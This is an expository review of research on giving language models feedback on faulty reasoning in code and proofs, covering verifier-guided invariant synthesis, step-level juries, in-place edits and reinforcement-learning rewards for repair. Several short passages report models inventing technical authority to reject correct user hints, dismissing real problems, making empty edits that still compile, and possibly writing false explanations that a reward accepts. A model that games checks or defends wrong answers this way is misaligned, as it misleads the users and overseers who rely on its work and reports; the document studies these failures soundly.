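Programmers often need to know that something holds on every run, which no single trace can show. For loops, they prove it with a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and still true after each iteration. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, had models look for invariants and used the mistakes in the models' own proofs as feedback. Their first example, translated from C into Python, is this:

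```
a = 0
j = 1
while j <= m:
    if unknown():
        a = a + 1
    else:
        a = a - 1
    j = j + 1
```

Here `m` is a positive whole number, and `unknown()` unpredictably returns true or false. The task is to prove that *a* ends up between −*m* and *m*. A suitable invariant is

−(*j* − 1) ≤ *a* ≤ *j* − 1 and 1 ≤ *j* ≤ *m* + 1.

It has to pass three checks:

- **It holds at the start.** At that point *a* is 0 and *j* is 1, so the first part reads 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0.
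- **Each iteration preserves it.** The value of *a* moves by 1 and *j* grows by 1, so the limits on *a* widen just enough. The loop runs only while *j* ≤ *m*, so *j* is never more than *m* + 1 afterwards.
- **It proves the goal.** When the loop ends, *j* is greater than *m*. Since *j* is also at most *m* + 1, it must equal *m* + 1, which puts *a* between −*m* and *m*.

GPT-4o proposed almost the same invariant but left out the upper limit on *j*. Its invariant was true but failed the third check. When Li and colleagues told it only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced its limits on *a* with −*m* ≤ *a* ≤ *m*. These new limits are the goal itself, and they fail the second check because *a* could rise from *m* to *m* + 1.

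Their tool, LORIS, gives more specific feedback:

1. The model proposes an invariant, and a program called Frama-C runs the three checks.
2. If a check fails, the model writes a proof, in numbered steps, that its invariant passes that check. GPT-4o's proof went from *j* > *m* to *j* = *m* + 1, and from there to the goal.
3. A second model translates each step into logic without judging whether it is true. (In the experiments, this was the same model in a separate session.) The first step becomes (*j* > *m*) ⇒ (*j* = *m* + 1).
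4. An SMT solver, a program that can test whether a formula holds for all values, checks each translated step. It rejects this one, since *j* could also be *m* + 2.
5. LORIS sends the model every failed step, with a note on whether the step relied on something unproved or drew a conclusion that does not follow.
6. The model revises its invariant. GPT-4o added *j* ≤ *m* + 1, and all three checks passed.

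To avoid reporting one mistake several times, LORIS lets later steps build on a conclusion that the solver has already rejected. A second failure in the same proof is therefore a separate error.

The method asks the model to prove a claim that Frama-C has just failed to prove. This helps because, if the claim is false, any proof of it must contain an error. It also matters less here whether the proof is a rationalisation, because a proof that the model made up afterwards can still contain the misconception that led to the flawed invariant.

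### How well the feedback worked

Li and colleagues ran LORIS five times on each of 460 C programs, for a total of 2,300 runs per model. The recovery rates in the table come from their counts of successful runs.

| Model | Right at first | Right after feedback | Never right | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,259 | 882 | 159 | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,028 | 1,067 | 205 | 83.9% |
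| GPT-4o mini | 722 | 1,162 | 416 | 73.6% |
| o4-mini | 700 | 1,352 | 248 | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,089 | 978 | 233 | 80.8% |

With LORIS, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 93.1% of its runs and solved 445 of the programs at least once. Two earlier tools that use counterexamples as feedback succeeded in about 85% of runs with the same model. LORIS used more tokens, about 11,000 per successful run compared with 5,100 and 2,800 for the earlier tools.

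Li and colleagues didn't test a plain success-or-failure message on the 460 programs, so we can't tell how much of this it would have achieved. Their evidence against such messages is GPT-4o's failed revision in the example above, along with earlier work in which they say the messages helped only a little. The comparison with the counterexample tools doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback either, because those tools also assemble invariants from pieces that the model supplies.

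The evidence is better that feedback did more than give the models extra attempts. In five attempts without feedback at each program, o4-mini solved 324 programs at least once. With feedback, it solved another 111 that it had failed all five times. When feedback led to a solution, it took an average of 1.19 rounds, so extra guesses are unlikely to explain most of that gain.

A verified invariant is also a stronger result than a correct output, because it holds for every value of *m* and every sequence of choices inside the loop. But LORIS stops as soon as the invariant passes, without prompting the model for a corrected proof. The last proof the solver checked is therefore the faulty one, and the study doesn't show whether the model could now write a sound one.

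Step-level feedback was least useful when the model had misunderstood the program as a whole. In one program, a branch that reversed the sign of a variable could never run. GPT-4.1 assumed that it could, and after feedback it tried to repair its reasoning about negative values instead of noticing that negative values never occurred. On another program, the model weakened its invariant after a failed check until the invariant no longer proved the goal.

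### When the translation is wrong

A step may also fail because it was mistranslated. Li and colleagues compared 108 translated steps from ten runs with the originals and found 90 (83.3%) correct. Only two of the ten runs had no translation errors. One typical mistake was to turn the instruction `x = x + 1` into an equation, which no number satisfies. Such errors can make LORIS flag a sound step as wrong and waste a round, but they can't make it accept a bad invariant, because Frama-C does the final check.

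The translator may also hide an error by leaving out a condition of the problem that the reasoning violates. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *VeryTrace*, which describes a similar system for mathematics, planning and family relationships. Their system therefore has a model write down the facts and conditions before any model translates the reasoning.

Translation matters more when there is no independent check at the end. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of 20 real bugs at Google in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. Gemini 2.0 Flash explained each bug five times, and human reviewers judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. A model then translated the explanations into simple facts, such as where a variable had no value and where its unset value went next. A logic program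 tested whether these facts formed a chain from the unset variable to the place where the program used it. It returned "YES" if they did and "DON'T KNOW" if they didn't.

With one translation per explanation, only 18 of the 88 valid explanations passed, mostly because the translator left out facts. Translating each explanation five times and pooling the facts raised the number to 36, covering 13 of the 20 bugs. The explaining model received no feedback, so the increase came from a better verifier rather than better explanations. With a stronger translator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27 passed after a single translation each.

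None of the 12 invalid explanations passed, so a "YES" was strong evidence that an explanation was valid. Even after five translations, 81% of the explanations that got a "DON'T KNOW" (52 of 64) were valid, compared with 88% of all explanations before any checking, so that result was only weak evidence of an error. A feedback loop that treated it as an error would mostly have the model revise explanations that were already valid.

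A "YES" from the logic program shows only that the claims fit together. Sistla and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the claims match the code. Pooling the translations makes this gap more important because the program searches only for a chain, so an invented fact can help an explanation pass but can never make it fail. Twelve invalid explanations are too few to show that such false passes are rare.

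In a second experiment, Sistla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether 20 pairs of code fragments were equivalent. It was wrong about eight pairs, and the verifier exposed six of those errors. In one of them, the fragments tested `str[i] != 0` and `i < len` in opposite orders. Gemini called them equivalent, but the fragment that tests `str[i] != 0` first can read past the end of the text.

The six caught errors are weak evidence of the verifier's accuracy. It gave the result "not equivalent" for 17 of the 20 pairs, including five that were equivalent, so a verifier that always gave that result would have caught the same six. The three "equivalent" results were all correct. Here too, the verifier was much more reliable at rejecting unsound claims than at accepting sound ones.

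### Naming, explaining or editing the faulty step

A verifier can report a faulty step in several ways. Qwen2.5-Coder's first explanation of `minPossibleSum(1, 1)`, which wrongly had the loop running once, can illustrate three of them.

| Method | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| Name the step | It tells the model that the step about the loop is wrong. |
| Explain the error | It adds that 1 < 1 is false, so the loop does not run. |
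| Edit in place | It changes "the loop runs once" to "the loop does not run", deletes what followed from the mistake, and lets the model continue from there. |

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, compared identifying only the faulty steps in a solution with also explaining the faults. They used 30 problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and had Nemotron 3 Super attempt each one 64 times. A jury of four other models read every solution, debated its faults and cited the steps where they occurred. The jury found faults in 877 of the 1,920 solutions, including 372 of the 384 with wrong answers. Nemotron then attempted those problems again from scratch, once with only the numbers of the faulty steps and once with an explanation and a severity rating for each fault as well.

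| Feedback | Wrong answers corrected (of 372) | Right answers lost (of 505) | Accuracy on the 877 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | not applicable | not applicable | 57.6% |
| Step numbers only | 146 (39.2%) | 27 (5.3%) | 71.2% |
| Step numbers, explanations and severity | 181 (48.7%) | 18 (3.6%) | 76.2% |

The explanations and ratings added five percentage points. When Wang and colleagues averaged by problem, the advantage was still 4.1 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 6.1. Some explanations included the correction itself, so part of the benefit may have come from telling the model what to write. The effect of the step numbers is also unclear, because no group tried again without any feedback.

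Step checking reopened 505 right answers that a verifier checking only final answers would have left alone. Reopening them lets the model fix flawed reasoning behind a right answer, but the model may also change the answer to a wrong one. The study counted the answers that became wrong but did not examine whether the reasoning improved in the others.

A jury can also misidentify faulty steps. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues measured how well a jury of three copies of GPT-OSS-120B both caught faulty steps and accepted sound ones. It scored 82.3 out of 100 on advanced mathematics but only 61.5 on a benchmark that also covered code and science.

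*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of correcting a model: sending it the correction as a message, or writing the correction into its answer. In both, GPT-5 mini, which had the correct solution, found the earliest serious error in the answer and wrote the correction. When the answer was edited, the correction replaced the faulty sentence, and everything after that sentence was deleted before the model continued.

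Three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each had ten turns to answer questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. Every model was more accurate with editing than with messages on every benchmark, and editing used 79.1% fewer tokens. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemma 3 4B reached 53% accuracy with editing, almost twice its accuracy with messages.

Messages failed in three ways. The model sometimes changed parts that had been right, sometimes repeated its old answer, and sometimes applied the correction but made a new mistake further on. Choi and colleagues used logic puzzles to measure this. The model had to fill in a grid, and each round of feedback gave the correct values for up to two or four wrong cells. They calculated

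- preservation, the share of right cells that stayed right;
- acceptance, the share of cells named in the feedback that became right; and
- unprompted correction, the share of wrong cells *not* named in the feedback that became right.

When feedback came as messages, acceptance fell between the fifth and ninth turns, and after the first few turns the models rarely corrected anything the feedback had not mentioned. Deleting the earlier turns didn't solve the problem. Editing kept acceptance higher in the later turns and produced more unprompted corrections, but it did somewhat worse on preservation and acceptance in the early turns.

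Unprompted correction is the most useful of the three for judging understanding. The model deserves no credit for a corrected step that the verifier wrote, but to correct other parts of the grid it has to work out some of the consequences. The same measure would work for code. After an edit to one line of a trace, the experimenter could count how many later values the model gets right without help.

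Editing works because, as Cox and colleagues found, models tend to continue from whatever their answer already contains, including misleading reasoning. A mistaken edit could therefore do more harm than a mistaken message, which the model can contradict. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested their feedback on code, and no study here compares all three methods on the same task.

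### Keeping answers and explanations apart

Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, tested PXP, a set of rules for dialogue. Every message from either side contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag showing how far the sender agrees with the other side.

| The sender agrees with | Tag |
|---|---|
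| Both the prediction and the explanation | Ratify |
| Only one of them | Revise, if the sender changes its own prediction or explanation; otherwise refute |
| Neither | Reject, except early in the dialogue, when the sender has to revise or refute instead |

The ordinary loop ended with GraniteCode's second reply about `isAcronym` because the answer was right, although the explanation was false. Under these rules, a PXP verifier with a sound explanation would have agreed with the prediction but disagreed with the explanation. It would have tagged its reply "refute", and the dialogue would have continued.

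The tags also formally define when a dialogue is intelligible. It is intelligible for one side if that side ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects, and two-way intelligible if this is true of both sides. It is "ultra-strong" for a side that only ratifies or revises, and revises at least once.

Mestha and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on diagnosing X-rays and planning how to make drug molecules, but not on code. Between 17 and 19 of every 20 dialogues were two-way intelligible. However, the X-ray test used a database of expert reports instead of a radiologist, and a second model decided whether two explanations agreed.

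For a code model, a record of this kind could show when the prediction and the explanation each changed, and whether one changed without the other. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's published results do not include this information.

The record can't show that an explanation is true, because the two sides may agree on something false. It also can't show whether the model understood the verifier's explanation or merely complied. A model that copies the verifier's prediction and explanation sends one "revise" and then a "ratify", which is enough to make the dialogue ultra-strong. Mestha and colleagues guarded against this in their tests with a database or other stand-in for the human by allowing the model to revise only if the change improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. They dropped that requirement in the tests with human chemists, where the tags alone can't show whether the model was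 persuaded or gave in.

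## Why models stay wrong after accurate feedback

A model can receive accurate feedback on its mistake and still get the next answer wrong for several reasons. It may generate arguments against the feedback, return to an earlier mistake, lack a fact that the feedback left out, or include the correction in its reasoning but fail to carry it out. Sometimes the feedback only appears accurate, and the verifier is wrong.

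### Ten rounds of near-perfect feedback

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much models improve with near-ideal feedback. A solver model answered a question. If the answer was wrong, a feedback model that had the correct answer, and for some tests a full worked solution, commented on the mistake. The solver then tried again, with all its earlier answers and the comments in view, for up to ten rounds. The solvers were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models. The nine sets of questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, but not code.

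The experiment had three levels of feedback:

- a bare verdict that the answer was wrong;
- comments that the solver wrote for itself in a separate step, with the correct answer in view; and
- comments by GPT-4.1 mini, which also had the correct answer.

A filter replaced the final answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared in a comment, so the solver could not copy it. For multiplication problems, the filter also hid the partial products, because the solver could have simply added them to get the answer.

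Better feedback helped a great deal. With GPT-4.1 mini's comments, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 and 96.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with about 47% and 86% when it was told only whether its answers were correct. But the solvers generally levelled off below their targets, the accuracy they would have reached by making full use of the feedback. Most of the gains came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15–25% below target on AIME and 3–8% below on GPQA. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no solver got above 20% on an unfamiliar version that used the rules of base 16.

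The GPQA result with bare verdicts shows most clearly that missing information was not the whole problem. Each question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would have every question right by its fourth attempt, yet Maverick still had about 14% of them wrong after ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues noticed that on multiple-choice questions, solvers often kept returning to one or two options, even though the prompt listed every answer they had already tried.

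To find out why errors persisted, the researchers had o4-mini sort the questions that Claude never got right. One category, "resistance", covers cases where the feedback was good but the model failed to use it.

| Test | Resistance, Claude 3.7 | Poor feedback, Claude 3.7 | Resistance, with thinking | Poor feedback, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 64.6% | 28.0% | 62.8% | 30.8% |
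| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 25.0% | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| GPQA | 100% | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's labels 96% of the time, but some of the percentages are based on very few questions. The 85.7% for GPQA could be six questions out of seven, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

"Resistance" is also a misleading name for what the table counts, because it includes both cases where the model ignores a correction and cases where it tries to apply the correction and fails. The instructions to o4-mini included a separate category for problems beyond the model's knowledge, but the published table has no column for it.

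One published example of resistance to feedback is ambiguous. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution, Llama 4 Scout answered wheat and cited the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. GPT-4.1 mini replied that the credit belonged to another cereal, without naming it. Scout answered wheat again, for the same reason. The test treated repeating a rejected option as a mistake, but the feedback included no evidence against wheat, and many histories do begin with Borlaug's wheat.

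Jiang and colleagues then looked for an explanation but mostly ruled out candidates. A solver's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether the solver would end up right, and neither did the number of reasoning steps required or the popularity of the people and things in the question, measured by Wikipedia page views. Different solvers also got stuck on different questions. Faulty questions or answer keys are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, because they would tend to make every solver fail.

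Changing how the solver chose its answers helped somewhat. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. The researchers then had the solver generate 25 answers per round, discarded those it had already given, and picked one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, though still not to the target. The filter keeps the solver from repeating answers already judged wrong, but it doesn't make the model better at using an explanation.

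All the solvers date from 2024 or 2025, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the problem persists. In Yen and colleagues' experiments of October 2026, described earlier, about a fifth of newer models' revisions addressed none of the feedback.

### Defending a wrong answer

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Journey*, observed coding assistants over much longer exchanges. Their benchmark, published in October, has 30 large programming tasks made up of 594 smaller ones. A language model plays the user, making requests, reporting problems and correcting the assistant. Another model judged the behaviour of 13 assistants turn by turn.

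One of its measures is the share of turns in which an assistant became more confident in a wrong direction, for example by inventing a technical authority to reject a correct hint from the user. The share was 5.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 23.3% for Qwen3.5-122B, the weakest assistant overall. Qwen's share was higher partly because it was wrong more often: it misjudged which code the user wanted changed in 61.6% of turns, compared with 30.7% for Opus. But if all the overconfident turns were among the misjudged ones, Qwen became more confident in about 38% of its misjudged turns and Opus in about 18%.

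Some assistants also identified a problem but then argued against fixing it. The judge could measure this only for open models, whose reasoning is visible. The Qwen and DeepSeek models dismissed a problem without good reason in 16–17% of turns, and most of those problems would have broken a requirement of the task. Hy3, a cheaper assistant with middling performance, did so in 4.1% of turns, so ability alone doesn't explain the behavior.

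### The pull of earlier mistakes

A model can also repeat a mistake without defending it, just because the mistake is in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, June 2026) measured this by planting up to ten wrong answers to a question in the conversation, as if the model had given them, and then asking the question again.

On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, five planted mistakes lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 36% on average. The effect grew with repetition in tests on smaller models, whose scores fell by 10–42% after one planted mistake and by 24–62% after five. The models were copying the planted mistakes. If they had only been confused, about a third of their wrong answers to four-option questions would have matched the planted one by chance. After two planted mistakes, 45–87% matched, depending on the model,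 and after ten, 75–99% did. The planted answers were chosen at random, so most were not mistakes that the model was especially likely to make by itself.

The user in this experiment never said that the earlier answers were wrong, and a model might reasonably take ten identical answers as a sign that they were right. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined models that were told of their failures. It tested six small models that issue commands to other software. When a command failed, the conversation record included the command and its error message, which made every model more likely to issue exactly the same command again. Before the failure, that command was not any model's most likely output on any test item. Afterwards, it was the most likely output on 19% of items. Nearly all of the effect came from having the command's text in the record, regardless of the message that followed. The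 models could sometimes interpret the message, but their tendency to copy the command outweighed its influence.

This explains why İşcan's small models did worse when the prompt included their failing code. But failed attempts don't always do harm. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on problems where a model's success rate started at zero. Given criticism from a much larger model, it solved 27.6% of them within four attempts, and 30.4% when the prompt also included other failed attempts. The difference is small, but it suggests that a model can cope with failed attempts when the prompt includes an explanation of what is wrong with them.

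### Facts that the feedback leaves out

Error messages can be accurate and still lack the information the model needs. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* with 304 Java methods from public projects. They removed the code that detects and reports abnormal situations, such as an attempt to start a service that is already running. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B then had to restore it so that the project's tests would pass. After a failure, the model received the compiler's output and the test errors, and it could attempt up to four repairs.

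In one condition, the model received only the method and the tests that described the abnormal situation. In the other, it also received facts about the project, such as which variables and functions it could use and how to create the project's own error objects. The table shows the share of methods that passed within five samples.

| Information in the prompt | Before repair | After four repairs | Share of failures corrected |
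|---|---|---|---|
| Method and tests only | 73.4% | 84.5% | 42% |
| The same, with project facts | 86.2% | 96.2% | 73% |

Giving the model the facts once, without feedback, worked slightly better than four rounds of repair without the facts. Feedback also corrected a larger share of the failures when the model had the facts. Most repairs succeeded in the first round or not at all, as one would expect if later messages kept reporting effects of the same missing facts.

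*SWE-Journey* provides similar evidence from simulated users who wanted the same software but had different levels of expertise. The table shows the average share of tests for the requested features that passed at the end.

| Simulated user | Turns per session | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | 13.6 | 23.0% |
| Product manager | 7.8 | 30.5% |
| New developer | 25.8 | 35.6% |
| Software architect | 25.9 | 78.5% |

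The new developer and the architect had almost the same number of turns, so extra rounds can't explain the 43-point gap between them. The architect's messages were probably more useful. When the assistants received all the requirements at once, with no conversation, they did worse than with the architect but better than with any of the other three users. An assistant that seems unable to take correction may therefore be getting corrections that don't identify the problem. However, the users were simulated, and they also differed in how closely they checked the work and how often they changed their minds.

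### When the verifier is wrong

Suppose a model correctly writes the `rstrip` function from the first section, which strips "a" and then "e". It also writes a test that wrongly requires `f("xxxxaaee")` to return "xxxx", so the correct program fails. If the model treats the test as correct, it can swap the two lines to make the program pass, and the wrong program will then pass in every later round.

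*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes incomplete feedback, which leaves the model guessing, from faulty feedback, which sends it in a particular wrong direction. When feedback is faulty, a model that follows instructions well may therefore do more damage than one that ignores them.

A model can give poor feedback even when it has the right answer. In Jiang and colleagues' table, poor feedback accounted for 25–31% of the persistent errors on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, although the feedback model, GPT-4.1 mini, had the correct answer to every question. It accounted for at most 14.3% on AIME and GPQA, which came with worked solutions. Without a worked solution, the feedback model had to produce the reasoning itself and could get it wrong. In one example, a homeowner had missed two insurance payments before her house burned down, and the solver had to identify the grounds on which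 she could still claim. GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly gave feedback that the insurer's duty depended on timely payment, which, according to o4-mini, led the solver away from the right theory.

A test the model wrote itself can also falsely reassure it. Some of the weaker assistants in SWE-Journey edited the wrong part of a program, passed a test they had written, and became more confident that they had found the right place.

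A verifier may be accurate about something other than correctness. In Kadam's experiments, a loop driven by a static analyser lowered the share of correct programs on one benchmark by up to 9.94 percentage points, even though the loop also ran the public tests. The loss did not appear on problems from programming contests held after the models were trained, so it may partly be due to the loop disrupting solutions the models had memorized from the benchmark.

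Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that an incomplete set of tests can easily make a repair look more successful than it is. For the model with project facts, repair raised the pass rate on the developers' tests by 10.0 points. When they added automatically generated tests of abnormal situations, the gain was only 3.3 points. This makes most of the original gain look doubtful, although the added tests record what the original code did, which may not always be what its developers needed.

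### Telling the causes apart

A transcript offers clues to the cause of a failure, and changing one thing in the conversation can test them.

| Cause | Sign in the transcript | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model defends its answer | It disputes the feedback or argues that nothing needs to change. | Present the answer as somebody else's. The model should now find the error. |
| Earlier mistakes pull it back | It accepts the feedback, then writes the same thing again. | Delete the failed attempts and keep the feedback. The repetition should stop. |
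| A fact is missing | It makes a different guess at the same point each time. | Supply the fact. The next attempt should succeed. |
| It can't carry out the correction | It applies the correction, then makes a new mistake further on. | Correct the next step too. It should get further before it fails. |
| The verifier is wrong | Its reasoning contradicts the feedback on something checkable. | Run the program or consult another source. The result should support the model. |

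The tests matter more than the signs, because what a model writes about its own revision may be a rationalisation. A model that apologises and then resubmits the same code may be copying, or it may have no better idea. The identical resubmissions in Yen and colleagues' coding tests could have either cause. Causes can also combine. Nam and colleagues point out that a model that can't solve a problem fills the conversation with its own wrong answers, which then make the right one harder to find.

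For `minPossibleSum`, the table would distinguish two failures. Suppose the model again answers 3 after feedback from the verifier that 1 < 1 is false. If it answers 1 once its first explanation is removed from the conversation, that explanation was leading it to repeat the error. If it still runs the loop once, it probably can't apply the loop condition.

### Rewarding more than one attempt

Training might teach a model to handle feedback better. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. When the model gets several attempts at each task, the designers must choose how to score them. If they score only the final result, the model can improve its score by getting more tasks right on the first attempt, without learning to fix a failed one.

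SCoRe, a 2024 method, addresses this problem. Nam and colleagues describe how it keeps the model's first attempt close to what the model would have written before this training, and rewards the second attempt for improving on the first. RLEF, also from 2024, used reinforcement learning to train code models with feedback from running their programs.

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis from May, rewarded early success instead. The model wrote programs in Dafny, a language with a verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what it must do. The model had four attempts. Success at attempt *t* earned

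0.75ᵗ⁻¹,

which is 1 for the first attempt, 0.75 for the second, 0.56 for the third and 0.42 for the fourth. A program that compiled but failed the proof earned 0.1, and one that did not compile earned nothing. Changing the specification or telling the verifier to skip a proof cost 0.5. At each repair, the model saw the task, its latest failed program and the verifier's messages, but no older attempts.

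Training raised the share of new tasks solved within four attempts from 5.4% to 31.1%. Nearly all of the gain came from better first attempts. In 320 recorded runs on new tasks, the model succeeded at the first attempt in 87 and repaired its failure in 3 of the other 233. In the training records, more than half of the runs that began with a failure ended in empty or nearly empty edits.

The model lacked examples of successful repair. The training records contain only 14, compared with 242 successes at the first attempt, so training had far less good behaviour to reinforce in fixing old programs than in writing new ones. The discount for late success does not explain the model's weakness at repair. Leaving aside the small rewards for failed programs, becoming one percentage point better at every repair would have raised the expected reward slightly more than becoming one point better at the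 first attempt. The reward for compiling may also have encouraged the empty edits. In one published run, the model replaced a serious attempt at a proof with almost nothing, and the result still compiled.

### Supplying examples of repair

In *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs* (2025), Gupta, Limperg and Ghai gave Qwen3-8B such examples directly. They trained it to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and tested it on competition problems with up to eight attempts each.

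1. The model first learned from about 120,000 finished proofs. Its accuracy rose from 6% to 38.9%, but it solved few problems after the first attempt and did better with eight independent attempts than with eight rounds of feedback.
2. It then learned to build proofs in stages, starting with an outline and filling in the gaps.
3. Finally, the training included about 27,000 corrected errors. Some paired a failed proof with a correct one. In others, a larger model had deliberately damaged a good proof, and the example showed Lean's error message and the repair.

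Accuracy was now 50.4% when the model saw the whole conversation and 58.6% when it saw only its latest attempt and Lean's response. So 8.2 of the 19.7 points gained since the first stage came from deleting old attempts at test time, not from training. This fits the evidence that models tend to repeat earlier mistakes when they can still see them. But a shorter prompt may also help in other ways, and deleting earlier turns did not solve the problem in Choi and colleagues' logic puzzles.

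Gupta and colleagues separated problems where the model completed an unfinished proof from those where it fixed a real error. They found that the last stage of training substantially increased the number of fixes, so the gain did not come only from completing unfinished proofs. With eight attempts and the shortened conversation, the final model also did better than earlier versions did with 32 independent attempts.

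Other kinds of training can raise accuracy while making responses to feedback worse. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) follows a chemistry model through three stages of training. Its accuracy after a neutral request to review its answers rose from 28.0% to 41.1%. But telling the model it was wrong, whether or not it was, lowered its accuracy by about 3 to 4 points after the first stage and about 9 after the last. It gave up 22–32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

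Nam and colleagues tried to train models to ignore earlier mistakes by planting wrong answers in the training conversations. These models scored 43% higher than ordinarily trained ones when the test conversation had mistakes planted in the model's turns, and 60% higher when the mistake came from the user. They did not reliably get better at correcting their own errors over several attempts. A model that ignores a wrong answer can do as well as if it had never seen it, but this doesn't help if the model couldn't solve the problem in the first place.

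### Rewards for part of a proof

Two studies from late 2026 gave models more detailed rewards. One of them, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), also used Dafny. Its verifier accepts a program only if it can prove many separate claims, such as that the result is correct or that the program never reads past the end of a list. Ma and colleagues rewarded the model for the weighted share of these claims that its program satisfied, added a large bonus for a complete proof, and penalized cheating. The model had up to 20 turns with the verifier, and a second model, trained only on proofs, could fill in missing steps.

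The table compares training methods for a 35-billion-parameter model. One task was to write a program and its proof, and the other was to restore the proof of a correct program.

| Training | Program and proof | Proof only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitating finished proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Reward for a complete proof only | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Reward for each part of the proof | 93.5% | 76.7% |

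The method compares several attempts at the same task and learns from differences in their scores. If all of them fail and all score zero, it learns nothing. Tan's thesis gives the chance that a group of *K* attempts contains both successes and failures as

1 − *p*ᴷ − (1 − *p*)ᴷ,

where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With four attempts and a *p* of 50%, the chance is 87.5%. With a *p* of 2%, it is about 8%. Partial rewards let the model learn from the other 92% of groups as well, because some failures are closer to a proof than others.

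The researchers chose each trained version by its score on the test problems, which makes all the trained results look somewhat better than they should, but that can't explain a gap of more than 22 points between the two rewards. The scores also don't separate first attempts from repairs, which is a larger limitation. The model may have become better at using the verifier's messages, or it may mostly have become better at writing programs, as Tan's model did.

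Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, tested repair more directly in November. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to fix failed proofs about Rust programs. Before each repair, the model had to write a counterexample to the faulty claim and explain what the counterexample showed.

In one case, a program worked through a list of share prices and recorded the best profit so far. The failed proof used a loop invariant that no pair of days in the whole list gave a higher profit than the one recorded. The verifier reported only that the invariant did not hold before the loop. The model's counterexample had prices of 5, 3 and 7. Before the loop starts, the recorded profit is 0, but buying at 5 and selling at 7 earns 2. The invariant should therefore cover only the days already processed.

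On 471 problems, with up to ten repair steps each, a version of the model trained to give ordinary explanations solved 39.3%. Training it to write counterexamples raised this to 50.5%. Adding reinforcement learning with a reward for complete proofs raised it to 53.7%, but worsened results on one of the seven problem sets. A further reward for including the necessary invariants and placing each one after those it depends on raised the total to 61.6%.

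### Why the training results differ

Tan's model and Gupta and colleagues' model both received accurate messages from a verifier, but only Gupta and colleagues' model learned to repair errors reliably. The clearest difference is that Gupta and colleagues gave their model thousands of successful repairs to imitate, while Tan's model had to discover repairs by chance. But imitating finished proofs alone taught the Lean model little about using feedback, and it made Ma and colleagues' model worse than it had been without training. A finished proof does not show how to repair a particular error.

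The rewards also differed in where they gave partial credit. Tan rewarded programs that compiled, and the share of attempts that did so rose from about 5% to 67%. Tan gave no further reward for progress between compiling and a complete proof, and the share of attempts with a complete proof reached only about 10%. Ma and colleagues' reward, and the one Sun and colleagues used for invariants, gave credit for this intermediate progress. The models, tasks and numbers of attempts differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit. Tan also warns that the multi-round run used a larger model than the single-round run it improved on.

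Some of the training seems to carry over to new cases. Ma and colleagues' model improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on Rust programs, although its training had included neither Rust nor the Rust verifier. Sun and colleagues gave their model's counterexamples to other models repairing the same failed proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 39.0% of the proofs with these counterexamples, compared with 31.4% with ordinary explanations.

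However, a false counterexample may still help a model repair a proof. Sun and colleagues based the reward on the repaired proof and the layout of the explanation, and did not check whether the counterexample could occur. The model could therefore learn to write a false explanation if the repair that followed it passed. The researchers acknowledge that the model sometimes invents steps in a program's run.
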